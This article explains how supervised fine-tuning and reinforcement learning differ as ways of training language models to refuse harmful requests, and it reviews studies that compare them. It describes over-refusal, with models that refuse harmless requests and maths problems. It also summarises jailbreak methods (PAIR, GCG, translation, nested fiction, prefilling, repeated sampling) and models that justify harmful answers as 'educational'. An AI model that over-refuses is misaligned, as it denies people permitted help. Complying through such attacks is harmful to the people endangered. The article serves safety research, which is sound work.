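# Why reinforcement learning may teach more robust harmlessness than supervised fine-tuning: own outputs, negative gradients and the KL penalty

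## How the two kinds of training differ, and what robustness means

In safety training, developers teach a language model to refuse harmful requests while still answering harmless ones. They use two main methods. In supervised fine-tuning (SFT), they collect prompts paired with good answers, including refusals, and train the model to reproduce those answers. In reinforcement learning (RL), the model writes its own answers, a rule or a second model grades them, and training makes the well-graded answers more likely. Most chatbots go through both, with SFT first.

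Models that learned to refuse through RL sometimes hold up better than SFT models when a harmful request arrives in a form the training prompts didn't cover. It is hard to say why, because RL differs from SFT in several ways at once: the model learns from its own outputs, training makes bad outputs less likely as well as good ones more likely, and a penalty often keeps the model close to its starting point. Separating these effects requires a few formulas and a careful definition of "robust", which can mean at least three things that need not occur together.

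### A refusal is a region of probability

A language model writes one token at a time, a token being a word or part of one. For a prompt $x$ it gives every possible next token a probability, draws one, adds it to the text and repeats. Multiplying the probabilities along the way gives the probability of a whole answer $y$:

$$\pi_\theta(y \mid x) = \prod_t \pi_\theta(y_t \mid x, y_{<t})$$

Here $\theta$ stands for the model's adjustable weights, $y_t$ for the token at position $t$, and $y_{<t}$ for the tokens before it. For each prompt, the model assigns a probability to every possible answer. If someone asks for a bomb recipe, many of the possible answers are refusals, some short and some with a lecture. Others are recipes, and the rest are neither, such as rambling or a paraphrase of the question. The chance that the model refuses is the total probability of all the refusals. Safety training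 moves probability to refusals, but some always stays on other answers.

That remainder is easy to miss when a model answers each request only once. In *Concerns in Benchmarking Jailbreaks*, Nguyen, Menon and colleagues (2026) gave Llama 2-7B, an older open model from Meta, 50 undisguised harmful requests. None of the requests succeeded with one answer each. With 100 answers per request, at an ordinary level of randomness, an AI judge found at least one successful answer for half of them. Nobody had established the judge's accuracy, and some of the outputs were incoherent, so the exact figure deserves little weight. Still, the result shows that one refusal is poor evidence of how much probability the model assigns to harmful answers.

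### Four training objectives

SFT minimises the following loss:

$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SFT}}(\theta) = -\,\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

$\mathcal{D}$ is a fixed set of prompts with answers, and $\mathbb{E}$ is the average over it. Since the logarithm of a product is a sum, each token of an answer adds its own term to the loss, and lowering the loss makes those tokens more probable. The formula includes no grades, no bad answers and no term that depends on the starting model.

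RL changes where the answers come from and attaches a weight to each. Lambert (2026), in *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, builds the whole family of algorithms on one expression, the policy gradient ("policy" is the RL word for the model being trained):

$$\nabla_\theta J(\theta) = \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\; y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[A(x,y)\,\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)\big]$$

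$J$ is the average reward. The term $\nabla_\theta \log \pi_\theta(y \mid x)$ is the direction of weight change that makes answer $y$ more likely. $A$, the advantage, is the answer's reward minus a baseline, typically an average reward. Subtracting the baseline doesn't change the expected update. The update makes answers with a positive advantage more likely and those with a negative advantage less likely. REINFORCE is the classic algorithm of this kind. GRPO, a newer one, draws a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each with the rest of the group.

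Suppose a model writes eight answers to a harmful request. Six are refusals and get a reward of 1, and two comply and get 0, so the average is 0.75. Subtracting that average gives each refusal a weight of +0.25 and each harmful answer a weight of −0.75, before any rescaling. If all eight had been refusals, every weight would be zero and the model would learn nothing from that prompt, whereas SFT on a written refusal would still make that refusal more likely.

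Developers often add a penalty for moving too far:

$$\max_\theta \;\; \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D},\,y\sim\pi_\theta}\big[r(x,y)\big] - \beta\, \mathbb{E}_{x\sim\mathcal{D}}\big[\text{KL}\big(\pi_\theta(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\big)\big]$$

Here $r$ is the reward, $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a frozen reference model, usually the SFT model from which RL started, and $\beta$ sets the strength of the penalty. KL divergence measures how far one distribution lies from another:

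$$\text{KL}(P\,\|\,Q) = \sum_y P(y)\log\frac{P(y)}{Q(y)}$$

The KL divergence is zero when the two models are identical. In the order used here, it grows large when the trained model often gives answers that the reference would almost never give. The reverse order puts more weight on answers that the reference gave often and the trained model has mostly stopped giving.

"Trained with a KL penalty" can describe several different methods, which Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2025) catalogue in *On the Design of KL-Regularized Policy Gradient Algorithms for LLM Reasoning*. Algorithms differ in the order of the two distributions, in how they estimate the divergence from samples, and in whether they subtract it from the reward or add it as a separate term. Some replace the reference model with a newer copy during training. According to Lambert, many recipes for training reasoning models drop the penalty.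 A model trained with $\beta = 0$ still moves a measurable distance from its start, called the realized KL, which can be small.

Direct preference optimization (DPO) starts from the same penalised objective and arrives at a loss that needs no sampling during training. Write $\Delta_\theta(y)$ for the log-probability of answer $y$ under the trained model minus its log-probability under the reference model. The loss is then

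$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{D}}\Big[\log\sigma\big(\beta\,[\Delta_\theta(y_c) - \Delta_\theta(y_r)]\big)\Big]$$

Each example holds a preferred answer $y_c$ and a rejected one $y_r$. The two $\Delta$ terms measure how far each answer's probability has moved from the reference, $\beta$ scales the difference between them, and $\sigma$ maps the result to a number between 0 and 1. The loss falls when the preferred answer's probability rises relative to the rejected one's, so the gradient pushes the first up and the second down. The trained model doesn't need to have written either answer. Lambert reports that for the open models Olmo 3 and SmolLM 3, developers took preferred answers from a large Qwen model and rejected ones from a tiny Qwen model.

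### Reading off the ingredients

All four methods share a skeleton, which *DeepSeekMath* (2024), the report that introduced GRPO, sets out. Apart from an average over tokens, every update has the form

$$\mathbb{E}_{(x,y)\sim \text{source}}\big[\,w \,\nabla_\theta\log\pi_\theta(y\mid x)\,\big]$$

For SFT, the source is a fixed file and the weight $w$ is always 1. For GRPO, the source is the model itself and $w$ depends on the reward. *Reinforcement Learning Fine-Tuning Enhances Activation Intensity and Diversity in the Internal Circuitry* (2025) gives a later version of the formula, in which $w$ can also depend on a reference model. The three things to check for any method are therefore where the answers come from, whether $w$ can be negative, and whether a reference model enters the objective.

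| Method | Who writes the training answers | Negative weights | Reference model |
|---|---|---|---|
| SFT | People, another model or an earlier version | No | No |
| Rejection sampling | The starting model, with bad answers filtered out | No | No |
| Online rejection sampling | The current model, with bad answers filtered out | No | No |
| DPO | Any source, fixed in advance | Yes, on the rejected answer | Yes |
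| REINFORCE and GRPO | The current model | Yes, on below-baseline answers | Only with a KL penalty |
| On-policy distillation | The current model | Yes, token by token | A teacher model takes its place |

The two rejection-sampling rows help separate the differences between SFT and RL. Both methods train only on good answers, as SFT does, but the model writes those answers itself. In the mathematics experiments of *DeepSeekMath*, sampling repeatedly from the current model (online rejection sampling) clearly beat sampling once from the starting model, and GRPO beat both. GRPO gave wrong answers negative weights, but this may not explain all of its advantage over online rejection sampling, because it also scaled every weight by a graded reward, whereas online rejection sampling treated all correct answers alike.

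SFT is marked "No" under negative weights in the table, but it still lowers some probabilities. Probabilities sum to one, so making a written refusal more likely makes other answers less likely, though SFT does not choose which ones. A negative gradient lowers the probability of a particular answer. The word "current" matters in the authorship column because a model's own answers become outdated as it trains. *On-Policy Distillation*, a 2025 report from the AI company Thinking Machines, describes running SFT on a Qwen model with that same model's samples. Every practical learning rate made it worse at following instructions. The company suggests that each finite batch changes the model a little, after which the stored answers no longer quite match what it would write.

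### Other differences that come along

A comparison between an SFT model and an RL model usually varies more than these ingredients.

The reward can carry information that the training examples lack. A grader that penalizes needless refusals, for example, teaches the model to distinguish them from warranted ones, which a dataset full of refusals does not. Lambert recalls chatbots in 2023 that refused to explain how to "kill" a Linux process, and argues that RL itself was not to blame. The developers' data guidelines and the instructions added in deployment helped determine how cautious the models became. If a grader's definition of harm is broader than the example writers', the RL model may look more robust for that reason alone.

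SFT also gives denser feedback, with a target for every token, while RL usually gives one number for the whole answer. Thinking Machines compares RL to learning chess from wins and losses without a coach. On-policy distillation is a helpful comparison because it trains on the model's own answers, as RL does, but gives feedback on every token. The student model writes an answer, and a teacher model assigns its own probability to each token. Each token's weight is the teacher's log-probability minus the student's, so training pushes down tokens to which the teacher assigns a lower probability than the student does. This can be a one-line code change to RL with a KL penalty, replacing the reference model with the teacher.

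SFT and RL also tend to use different prompts. SFT needs a written answer for every prompt, whereas RL needs only the prompt and a grader, so developers can use more prompts and stranger ones. OpenAI's InstructGPT, an influential early recipe, used roughly 10,000 written examples for SFT and a separate 31,000 prompts for RL. If only the RL prompts include disguised requests, a lower failure rate on such requests may simply reflect the difference in prompts. An RL model has also usually been through SFT already, so it has had more training than an SFT-only model.

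### Three outcomes under one name

Researchers call a model robust when it passes any of three quite different tests.

*Jailbreak resistance* means refusing harmful requests that are unlike the training prompts because the harm or the disguise is new. The attacker can change the prompt but not the weights.

*Durability* means that refusals survive when someone later fine-tunes the model, whether or not they mean to remove them. Chouldechova, Cooper and colleagues (2026), in *Comparison requires valid measurement*, leave fine-tuning attacks out of their analysis of jailbreak scores because these attacks need a different experimental setup. Behaviors learned in post-training can be fragile. When Thinking Machines fine-tuned a Qwen model on company documents alone, its instruction-following score fell from 85% to 45%. Replacing 30% of the documents with chat data held the score at 79%. This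 is only an analogy, since following instructions is a different behavior from refusing.

*Retention* means keeping refusals while the model learns something unrelated, such as mathematics. Retention and durability experiments both train a model twice and then count refusals, but they compare SFT with RL at different stages. A durability experiment compares them as ways of teaching refusals, then gives both models the same later fine-tuning. A retention experiment starts from one model that already refuses and compares them as ways of teaching the mathematics.

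An ingredient of training can help with one of these kinds of robustness and not another. In a retention experiment, for example, the reference model already refuses harmful requests, so the KL penalty tends to preserve refusals. In safety training, the reference model may still comply with many harmful requests, and then the same penalty pulls towards compliance. After release, people who fine-tune the model don't have to include a penalty, so any gain in durability would have to come from the weights the earlier training produced.

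Training on the model's own answers may help preserve refusals during later training, but it can also limit what safety training teaches. A model that learns mathematics from its own solutions stays close to how it already writes, which plausibly preserves its refusals. During safety training, however, a model that already refuses every training prompt produces only refusals, so it gets equal rewards and stops learning, even if many disguised requests would still get past it. A negative gradient may make harmful answers unlikely enough for the model to resist new disguises that lead to the same answers, but later fine-tuning on those answers directly raises their probability again.

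### Scoring safety, and scoring refusals that go too far

The usual measure of jailbreak resistance is the attack success rate (ASR), the share of harmful requests that the model ends up answering harmfully. With $n$ requests and up to $K$ answers to each,

$$\text{ASR} = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\mathbf{1}\big[\text{the judge marks at least one answer to request } i \text{ as harmful}\big]$$

where $\mathbf{1}[\cdot]$ is 1 if the statement holds and 0 otherwise. The number of tries matters a great deal. If each answer has an independent chance $p$ of being harmful, the chance of at least one success is $1-(1-p)^K$. Nguyen and colleagues give the example of $p = 0.01$, for which the rate climbs from 1% with one try to about 60% with 90.

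The choice of judge can matter even more. The same researchers scored eight attacks on three models with a test that counted any answer without a stock refusal phrase as a success, with a trained classifier, and with a language model following written criteria. Attacks that translated the request into a language such as Zulu or Hmong succeeded 96.0% of the time according to the phrase test and 2.7% according to the language model. The researchers read 50 of one model's final answers and found that 31 only translated the request back into English. No judge was consistently stricter than the others. An attack built on nested science-fiction stories succeeded 0% of the time according to the classifier and 37.3% according to the language model.

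These quirks bear directly on SFT against RL. SFT on written refusals probably teaches the stock phrases that a phrase test looks for, while an RL model may settle on wording of its own and look less safe than it is. The written criteria bring a different risk. They score an answer as

$$z = (1-r)\,\frac{s+c-2}{8}$$

with $r = 1$ for a refusal and with $s$ and $c$ rating how specific and how convincing the answer is, from 1 to 5. An attack counts as successful above 0.5. A model that complies but gives vague, useless answers therefore counts as safe. Chouldechova and colleagues put the general rule in two parts: two ASRs are comparable only if they estimate comparable quantities and both measure them validly. Here that means the same requests, attacks, number of tries, sampling settings and judge for both models, and a judge that copes with both styles of answer.

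A model can also get an ASR of 0% simply by refusing everything. In *SafeSteer* (2026), a teacher model steered towards refusal turned down nearly all of 805 harmless instructions. *SafeSteer* used this teacher only as a source of refusal signals, and the student trained from it did not learn to refuse harmless instructions in the same way.

The second measure is therefore over-refusal, the share of harmless requests that a model refuses. To test for it, Cui, Chiang and colleagues (2024), in *OR-Bench*, built 80,000 prompts by rewriting harmful requests into safe ones that still sound risky. They counted refusals by keyword on the full set and with GPT-4 on a hard subset of about 1,000, and added 600 harmful prompts to identify models that answer everything. Some researchers combine both kinds of error into one figure. *Towards Safer Large Reasoning Models by Promoting Safety Decision-Making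 before Chain-of-Thought Generation* (2026) uses an F1 score, which balances the share of harmful requests refused against the share of refusals that were warranted. But with equal numbers of harmful and harmless prompts, a model that refuses everything gets an F1 of 0.67, so the two separate rates are more informative.

Cui and colleagues found a rank correlation of 0.89 between safety and over-refusal across 32 older models. But *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open models, found essentially no correlation between over-refusal and harmful compliance (r = −0.032). The results may differ partly because the earlier study counted a harmful prompt as handled safely only if the model refused, while the audit also accepted answers that engaged without doing harm. But the extremes in the audit are hard to explain that way. Airavata, a 7-billion-parameter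 Indian model, refused 40.7% of harmless prompts and still produced unsafe content for 11.7% of harmful ones. Qwen-2.5-7B, which is about the same size, was below 1% on both measures.

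## How much safer RL-trained models are in direct comparisons

When researchers train the same model on safety data once with SFT and once with RL, the RL version is usually safer. The gap ranges from two or three points out of 100 on some benchmarks to more than twenty under one kind of jailbreak. In one experiment the SFT model resisted harmful requests better, but it also refused most harmless ones. The size of the measured gap depends a good deal on how well the researchers did the SFT.

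### Same prompts, two kinds of training

*Beyond SFT* (Jia, Baracaldo and Liu, 2025) compared the two methods on reasoning models, which write out a chain of thought before they answer. These models can be much less safe than ordinary chatbots of the same size. On questions about deception, DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-7B scored 0.35 out of 1 for safety, while Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct scored 0.91.

For SFT, they used STAR-1, a set of about 1,000 prompts with reasoning and answers distilled from the large model DeepSeek-R1. For RL, they used the same prompts, but the model wrote its own answers and an off-the-shelf reward model graded them. They trained with REINFORCE++, a version of REINFORCE that rescales the advantages and adds a KL penalty at every token.

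They tested the resulting models on two benchmarks. AttaQ consists of adversarial questions, and a reward model scores the answers from 0 to 1. AIR-Bench covers 314 kinds of risk, and its score is how often the model refuses, as judged by GPT-4o. The DeepSeek model started at 0.37 on AttaQ and 0.26 on AIR-Bench. SFT raised these scores to 0.76 and 0.59, and RL raised them to 0.78 and 0.66. On Qwen3-8B, SFT reached 0.78 and 0.51, and RL reached 0.81 and 0.58. RL scored higher in all four comparisons, by 0.02 or 0.03 on AttaQ and by 0.07 on AIR-Bench.

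The choice of SFT data made a much bigger difference. Training the DeepSeek model on SafeChain, another safety dataset, left its AttaQ score unchanged at 0.37. On Qwen3-8B, SafeChain lowered the score from 0.73 to 0.49. Comparing RL with SafeChain alone would have shown a gap of 0.41 on the DeepSeek model, about twenty times the gap with STAR-1.

Neither benchmark measures whether RL also made the models refuse harmless requests, and on AIR-Bench a model that refuses more readily scores higher. Jia and colleagues also note that they didn't test targeted jailbreaks, so their result applies to risky requests in general and is little evidence of how the models handle disguised ones.

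Kim, Tajwar and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning as an Adaptive Defense for Safety*, did test jailbreaks, and they held more of the training fixed. They first gave Qwen-2.5-1.5B-Instruct a light round of SFT on reasoning traces from DeepSeek-R1. From there they trained it further in several ways, with the same prompts and roughly the same amount of computation:

- In the SFT version, the model learned to reproduce eight more DeepSeek-R1 traces per prompt.
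- In the DPO version, it learned from four pairs per prompt, which the researchers made by ranking eight stored answers with the reward they used for RL. They also added an SFT term on the preferred answers.
- In the RL version, it wrote eight answers of its own per prompt and learned from them with GRPO. A moderation tool graded answers to harmful prompts, and a general preference model graded answers to harmless ones.
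- A second RL version left out the chain of thought, both in RL and in the first round of SFT.

To capture the trade-off with over-refusal, the researchers trained each version five times, varying the share of harmful prompts among the 2,000 in the mix from 10% to 90%. This gives a curve for each method, with one axis showing the share of attacks the model withstood, averaged over four attacks on 400 harmful requests, and the other showing how often it answered harmless questions that sound alarming.

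RL with reasoning had the best curve. RL without reasoning came second, ahead of SFT with reasoning. Raising the share of harmful prompts made the RL models safer and more likely to refuse, but it barely changed the SFT and DPO models. Trying other SFT settings didn't fix this.

The RL model's lead was largest under PAIR, an attack in which a second language model keeps rewording the request. With an even mix of prompts, the RL model resisted 94.5% of PAIR attacks and the SFT model 73.0%. These figures count only responses in which the model properly closed its reasoning before answering, which nearly all did. Under GCG, where the attacker uses the model's weights to search for a string of text that makes it comply, the figures were 92.8% and 82.7%. But GCG often disrupted the RL model's format, so only 69% of its responses counted, compared with 92% for the SFT model.

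SFT with reasoning was safer than RL without reasoning under the GCG attack, but less safe under PAIR. Kim and colleagues attribute the GCG result to the format. Their version of GCG targets the start of the reasoning, and a reasoning model sometimes writes something harmful there but then gives a safe final answer. A model without reasoning has no later step in which to recover. If only one of the models being compared uses reasoning, an effect of reasoning can therefore be mistaken for an effect of SFT or RL.

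They also suggest that RL with reasoning works because it separates harmful from harmless prompts more cleanly inside the model. They reduced the model's internal representations to two dimensions and measured the margin between GCG attacks and harmless questions that sound alarming. The margin was 2.21 for RL with reasoning, 1.45 for DPO, 1.03 for SFT and 0.88 for RL without reasoning. But RL without reasoning was still safer than SFT on average, so the margin doesn't explain why RL beat SFT.

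When RL training used only harmful prompts, the reward climbed to almost 1, but the answers got much shorter and the model began refusing harmless requests too. A heavier first round of SFT left RL with a worse range of trade-offs, apparently because the model's answers then varied less, which left RL less to explore.

The researchers matched the prompts and the computation, but the SFT and RL models learned from different judgments of what is safe. The SFT model copied DeepSeek-R1, while the RL model got a moderation score for every answer to a harmful prompt. This difference may explain some of the RL model's lead.

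### Bigger gaps from looser comparisons

The most dramatic results come from *Rethinking the Evaluation of Alignment Methods* (Janiak, Moska and colleagues, 2026). They started with LLaMA-7B, an early open model, fine-tuned it on general instructions with SFT, and then trained the result further with each of four methods: PPO, DPO, KTO and ORPO. PPO is an older relative of GRPO that uses a second network to estimate the baseline. KTO and ORPO are related to DPO. KTO learns from single answers labelled good or bad, so it doesn't need pairs. ORPO adds a preference term to the ordinary SFT loss and uses no reference model.

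They also tried best-of-16, in which the SFT model writes 16 answers and PPO's reward model picks one, with no further training. The table shows the share of harmful prompts that each model answered harmfully, according to a larger language model whose verdicts matched human ones 98% of the time.

| Method | Prompts like the training data | BeaverTails (new) | DataAdvisor (new) |
|---|---|---|---|
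| SFT | 19.5% | 58.1% | 91.3% |
| Best-of-16 | 8.0% | 45.3% | 73.9% |
| ORPO | 8.5% | 41.6% | 45.8% |
| KTO | 4.0% | 28.6% | 34.3% |
| DPO | 1.5% | 11.0% | 2.4% |
| PPO | 5.2% | 17.9% | 2.0% |

The fall from 91.3% to 2.0% between the top and bottom rows of the table mostly reflects the effect of any safety training, rather than the advantage of RL over SFT. Janiak and colleagues trained the SFT model on general instructions only, while the four methods below best-of-16 also used about 10,800 safety examples.

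The other rows are more informative. Best-of-16 measures the gain from using the reward model to choose among answers the SFT model already writes. On DataAdvisor the gain was small, presumably because the SFT model wrote few or no refusals for many prompts. To do better, PPO had to change what the model writes.

DPO did about as well as PPO, and better on two of the three test sets, without sampling any answers from the model during training. In this setup, a model could become just as safe without learning from its own outputs, but that may not hold for other models. When the researchers repeated the experiment on Qwen2, without PPO, the DPO model gave harmful answers to 42% of the prompts in each of the two new sets, compared with 16% to 17% for the KTO model.

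Li, Zeng and colleagues (2025) make a similar comparison in *GSPR* for a safety classifier, a model that reads a prompt or an answer, labels it safe or unsafe, and names any rule it breaks. The classifier doesn't have to refuse requests, so the results bear on jailbreak resistance only by analogy. They do show whether RL helps a model apply safety rules in new settings, because the four test sets came with rules that weren't in training.

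Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct correctly labelled 91.8% of the test cases as safe or unsafe when trained with SFT, 93.5% with PPO and 92.8% with GRPO. The differences were larger for naming the broken rule, where accuracy was 62.2% with SFT, 76.4% with PPO and 79.7% with GRPO. Almost all of the accuracy gap in naming the rule came from two of the test sets. On a third, all three methods were within half a percentage point of each other.

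The GRPO figure is identical to the result for a model that first had SFT on 1,383 explanations written by Google's Gemini. When Li and colleagues ran GRPO without that warm-up, it scored 91.0% and 56.1%, worse than SFT on both measures. The warm-up alone scored 72.6% on naming the rule, ten points above the SFT model in the comparison. So good SFT examples accounted for much of GRPO's apparent lead over SFT. PPO's lead is harder to dismiss, because the researchers say that model had no warm-up.

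### A case where SFT looks safer

Xue, Qi and colleagues (2026), in *Deactivating Refusal Triggers*, got the opposite ranking on harmful requests. They took an "uncensored" Llama 3 8B, which answers most harmful requests, and taught it to refuse with SFT and with PPO. The PPO version used a rule-based reward and a KL penalty. Both methods trained on a mix of harmful and harmless prompts, and the researchers tried two harmless sets. One was Alpaca, a general collection of about 22,000 instructions. The other was 248 prompts that they made by having GPT-4o remove the harm from the harmful training prompts and keep the rest of the wording.

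| Training | Harmful requests answered | Ordinary requests refused | Maths problems refused | Alarming but harmless requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 85.7% | 5.0% | 0% | 16.8% |
| SFT with Alpaca | 1.4% | 57.2% | 95.8% | 99.9% |
| PPO with Alpaca | 8.2% | 6.7% | 0% | 98.5% |
| SFT with matched prompts | 8.0% | 21.1% | 1.0% | 59.2% |
| PPO with matched prompts | 25.3% | 4.4% | 0% | 57.1% |

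SFT let fewer harmful requests through with either set of harmless prompts, but with Alpaca it did so by refusing more than half of ordinary requests and nearly all grade-school maths problems. Xue and colleagues think the SFT model had learned to refuse in response to harmless cues that happened to appear in harmful prompts, such as "Can you help me". It refused 71% of harmful training prompts with the harmful content removed, up from less than 4% before training.

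The two middle rows of trained models make a fairer comparison, since PPO with Alpaca and SFT with matched prompts let through almost the same share of harmful requests, about 8%. PPO refused fewer ordinary requests, but SFT refused far fewer of the alarming but harmless ones. The two models were trained on different harmless prompts, so the comparison doesn't isolate the effect of the training method.

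The researchers identified refusals by stock phrases, which may undercount an RL model's refusals. Undercounting probably isn't the main explanation here, because on HEx-PHI, another set of harmful requests, all but 0.3% of answers from PPO with Alpaca contained one of the phrases. The larger limitation is that the harmful requests were undisguised. A model that refuses most things would probably withstand many jailbreaks too, but this experiment didn't compare PPO and SFT on them.

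### When SFT is weak because the training was weak

RL may beat SFT only because the SFT was done badly. *Rethinking Generalization in Reasoning SFT* (Ren, Wang and colleagues, 2026) makes a strong case that this has happened in research on reasoning. It covers mathematics and science, not refusal, but the same mistakes are easy to make in safety training.

They trained Qwen3-14B-Base on about 20,000 maths problems with long worked solutions from a larger model. After one pass through the data, the model was much better at maths but had improved little on some other kinds of reasoning and had become worse at following instructions. This matches the common finding that SFT doesn't generalize. They then continued training, for a total of eight passes. Scores outside maths often fell early in training, then recovered and ended higher than they started. On GPQA-Diamond, a set of graduate-level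 science questions, the model's score rose from 44.1% before training to 63.3%.

Repeating examples seems to help in itself. With the number of updates fixed at 640, eight passes over 2,500 examples gave 59.9% on the science questions, while one pass over 20,000 examples gave 46.8%. Researchers who stop after one pass, as some have, can end up measuring SFT when its performance is near its worst.

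When the researchers kept the maths problems but swapped in short human-written solutions of mixed quality, the science score fell to 38.4%, below the untrained model. Smaller models also benefited less, and a 1.7-billion-parameter model gained almost nothing from the same data or got worse. The researchers suspect that small models copy the length of the worked solutions without learning the method.

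They also ran GRPO on the same model and problems for the same number of updates, and SFT did better on all five reasoning benchmarks. They don't conclude that SFT is better in general, since the two runs used different amounts of computation and GRPO is sensitive to the choice of reward. Still, the result shows that the usual ranking of RL above SFT can be reversed.

Some of the safety comparisons may have the same problems. Jia and colleagues ran five passes over STAR-1, but with about 1,000 examples and batches of 256, that is only around 20 updates. They stopped after one pass over the larger SafeChain dataset because longer training damaged the model's reasoning. Kim and colleagues used a 1.5-billion-parameter model and long DeepSeek-R1 traces, which is close to the setting where Ren and colleagues found SFT weakest. A larger model might have learned more from those traces and narrowed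 the gap with RL.

That is a reason to run the experiment, but it doesn't show what the result would be. More SFT could also make over-refusal worse. Learning to reason better doesn't make a model safer either. The same long maths training that improved the models' science scores also made them more likely to answer harmful requests. They often produced reasoning that justified answering, for example that the request was "for educational purposes".

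Better data can make SFT models safer. *Beyond Refusal Patterns* (October 2026) replaces stock refusals with answers that fit a defined "safe role" across many situations. It reports that SFT on these answers held up better than standard SFT against unfamiliar kinds of jailbreak, and much better against prefilling, in which the attacker writes the first words of the model's answer. This training also reduced over-refusal. Both methods are SFT, so at least part of the fragility that people attribute to SFT comes from the content of the training examples.

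### What each comparison changes at once

Even if RL-trained models were reliably much safer, we couldn't tell why from that alone. The table lists what changes from the first method to the second in each comparison.

| Comparison | Learning from own answers | Negative gradient | KL penalty or reference model | What else differs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jia and colleagues: SFT to REINFORCE++ | Added | Added | Added | A reward model's judgments; amount of training |
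| Kim and colleagues: SFT to GRPO | Added | Added | Added, but weak | Moderation scores replace DeepSeek-R1's example |
| Janiak and colleagues: SFT to PPO | Added | Added | Added | All of the safety data |
| Li and colleagues: SFT to GRPO | Added | Added | Added | A warm-up on Gemini's explanations |
| Xue and colleagues: SFT to PPO | Added | Added | Added | A rule-based reward |
| Kim and colleagues: DPO to GRPO | Added | In both | In both | An SFT term in DPO; how the reward enters training |
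| Janiak and colleagues: DPO to PPO | Added | In both | In both | A separate reward model; learning rate |

The comparisons in the first five rows change all three ingredients at once, so any one of them could explain the whole difference. The difference could also come entirely from what is listed in the last column. Repeating these experiments on more models would show how often RL produces the safer model, but not which ingredient is responsible.

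The last two rows come closer, because DPO already has negative gradients and a reference model, so going from DPO to RL mainly adds learning from the model's own current answers. But the two results conflict. Kim and colleagues found that RL had a clearly better trade-off than DPO, while Janiak and colleagues found the two methods about equally safe.

The studies may conflict because they trained the model against different kinds of answers. Janiak and colleagues picked safety examples in which one answer was safe and the other unsafe, so every such pair taught the model to avoid a harmful answer. Kim and colleagues paired answers by reward ranking, which can pair two safe answers, and DPO then makes one of them less likely for no safety reason. If this explains the conflict, a negative gradient helps only when it applies to harmful answers, and RL's advantage in the first study came partly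 from finding such answers in the model's own outputs. The studies also differ in model, data and attacks, so this remains a guess until someone varies only the pairs.

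## Experiments that change one ingredient at a time

To find out which ingredient matters, researchers have to vary them separately. The usual design crosses two of them. The training answers come either from outside or from the model itself, and the training either includes a negative gradient or leaves it out. That gives four kinds of method:

| | No negative gradient | Negative gradient |
|---|---|---|
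| Outside answers | SFT | DPO and its relatives |
| The model's own current answers | SFT on the good answers, sampled afresh at each step | GRPO |

If learning from its own answers helps a model, both methods in the bottom row should do well. If the negative gradient helps, both methods in the right-hand column should do well. The KL penalty is simpler to study because researchers can run the same RL algorithm with the penalty and without it ($\beta = 0$).

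Most of these experiments measure forgetting. In them, training on the model's own answers made most of the difference, while the negative gradient and the KL penalty usually made little. In an earlier set of experiments on learning preferences, the negative gradient also helped a good deal.

### Learning preferences

This design goes back to *Preference Fine-Tuning of LLMs Should Leverage Suboptimal, On-Policy Data* (Tajwar, Singh and colleagues, 2024). The paper sorts existing methods by whether the current model writes the answers, whether training reuses each answer for several updates, and whether training lowers the probability of any answers. It compares methods from the different groups on a toy problem with ten-token answers, on language models rewarded for the length of their answers, and on language models trained with ordinary preference data.

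To study the first ingredient, they varied how stale the model's own answers were. The model wrote a batch of answers and then trained on them in portions of 64. With a batch of 64, every update used fresh answers, but with a batch of 256, the later updates used answers from an earlier version of the model. When the reward favoured very short answers, which the starting model rarely wrote, fresher answers led to faster learning and a better final model. When the reward favoured answers of average length, freshness hardly mattered. On the preference data, fresher answers again gave higher rewards.

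The experiments on the negative gradient used a fixed set of answers and changed only what the training did with them. In the toy problem, adding a term that lowered the probability of worse answers substantially improved a method that raised the probability of the best of several stored answers. With language models, DPO beat SFT trained on the preferred answers when the goal was short answers, and also on two sets of preference data. The two methods tied when the goal was average-length answers.

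The ingredients also worked well together. Tajwar and colleagues had the current model write answers, ranked them with a reward model, and ran DPO on the resulting pairs. On the short-answer tasks, the model learned faster and ended up performing better than with ordinary DPO, RL, or SFT on its own good answers.

Both ingredients beat plain SFT on stored answers, mainly when the starting model rarely produced good answers. If that carries over to safety, the choice of method should matter little for openly harmful requests that a chat model already refuses, and more for disguised ones that it usually answers.

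In these experiments, SFT on only the preferred answers also made the rejected answers more likely on prompts the model hadn't trained on. Preferred and rejected answers to the same question have a lot in common, so a model that learns to write one presumably gets better at writing the other. DPO widened the gap between their probabilities, but with a small model it did so by making both less likely. The probability went to answers in neither group, since a negative gradient lowers the probability of an answer without determining which answers replace it.

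These experiments scored each model by the average reward of its answers, or by their length in the length tasks. These scores measure how well the model learned the preference it was taught, but not what it lost during training.

### Learning chemistry and keeping everything else

Shenfeld, Pari and Agrawal (2025), in *RL's Razor*, used the same four-way design to study forgetting. They taught Qwen 2.5 3B-Instruct to answer chemistry questions, and tested what it had kept on six unrelated benchmarks that cover common sense, factual knowledge, following instructions and programming. They used no KL penalty, so the penalty can't explain any difference between the methods. They compared:

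- GRPO, with its usual negative weights.
- "1–0 REINFORCE", where the model also writes the answers, but correct ones get a weight of 1 and wrong ones get 0.
- SFT on correct answers from an outside source.
- SimPO, which uses the same correct answers as SFT and pairs them with wrong answers from another model.

SimPO is close to DPO but has no reference model. In the notation used earlier for DPO, its loss here was

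$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{SimPO}} = -\,\mathbb{E}\big[\log\sigma\big(\log\pi_\theta(y_c\mid x)-\log\pi_\theta(y_r\mid x)-1\big)\big]$$

Shenfeld and colleagues compared how much each model had forgotten at a given level of accuracy in chemistry, since a model may forget little simply because it learned little. 1–0 REINFORCE behaved much like GRPO, and SimPO much like SFT. Models trained on their own answers, with GRPO or 1–0 REINFORCE, forgot less, and the negative gradient made little difference whether or not the answers were the model's own. These models also stayed closer to their starting point, as measured by KL divergence, which the researchers think is why they forgot less.

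This is the cleanest test of the two ingredients, but it covers only one model and one subject. Its only stored negatives are wrong answers from a different model, and making those less likely may have little effect on the trained model's own mistakes.

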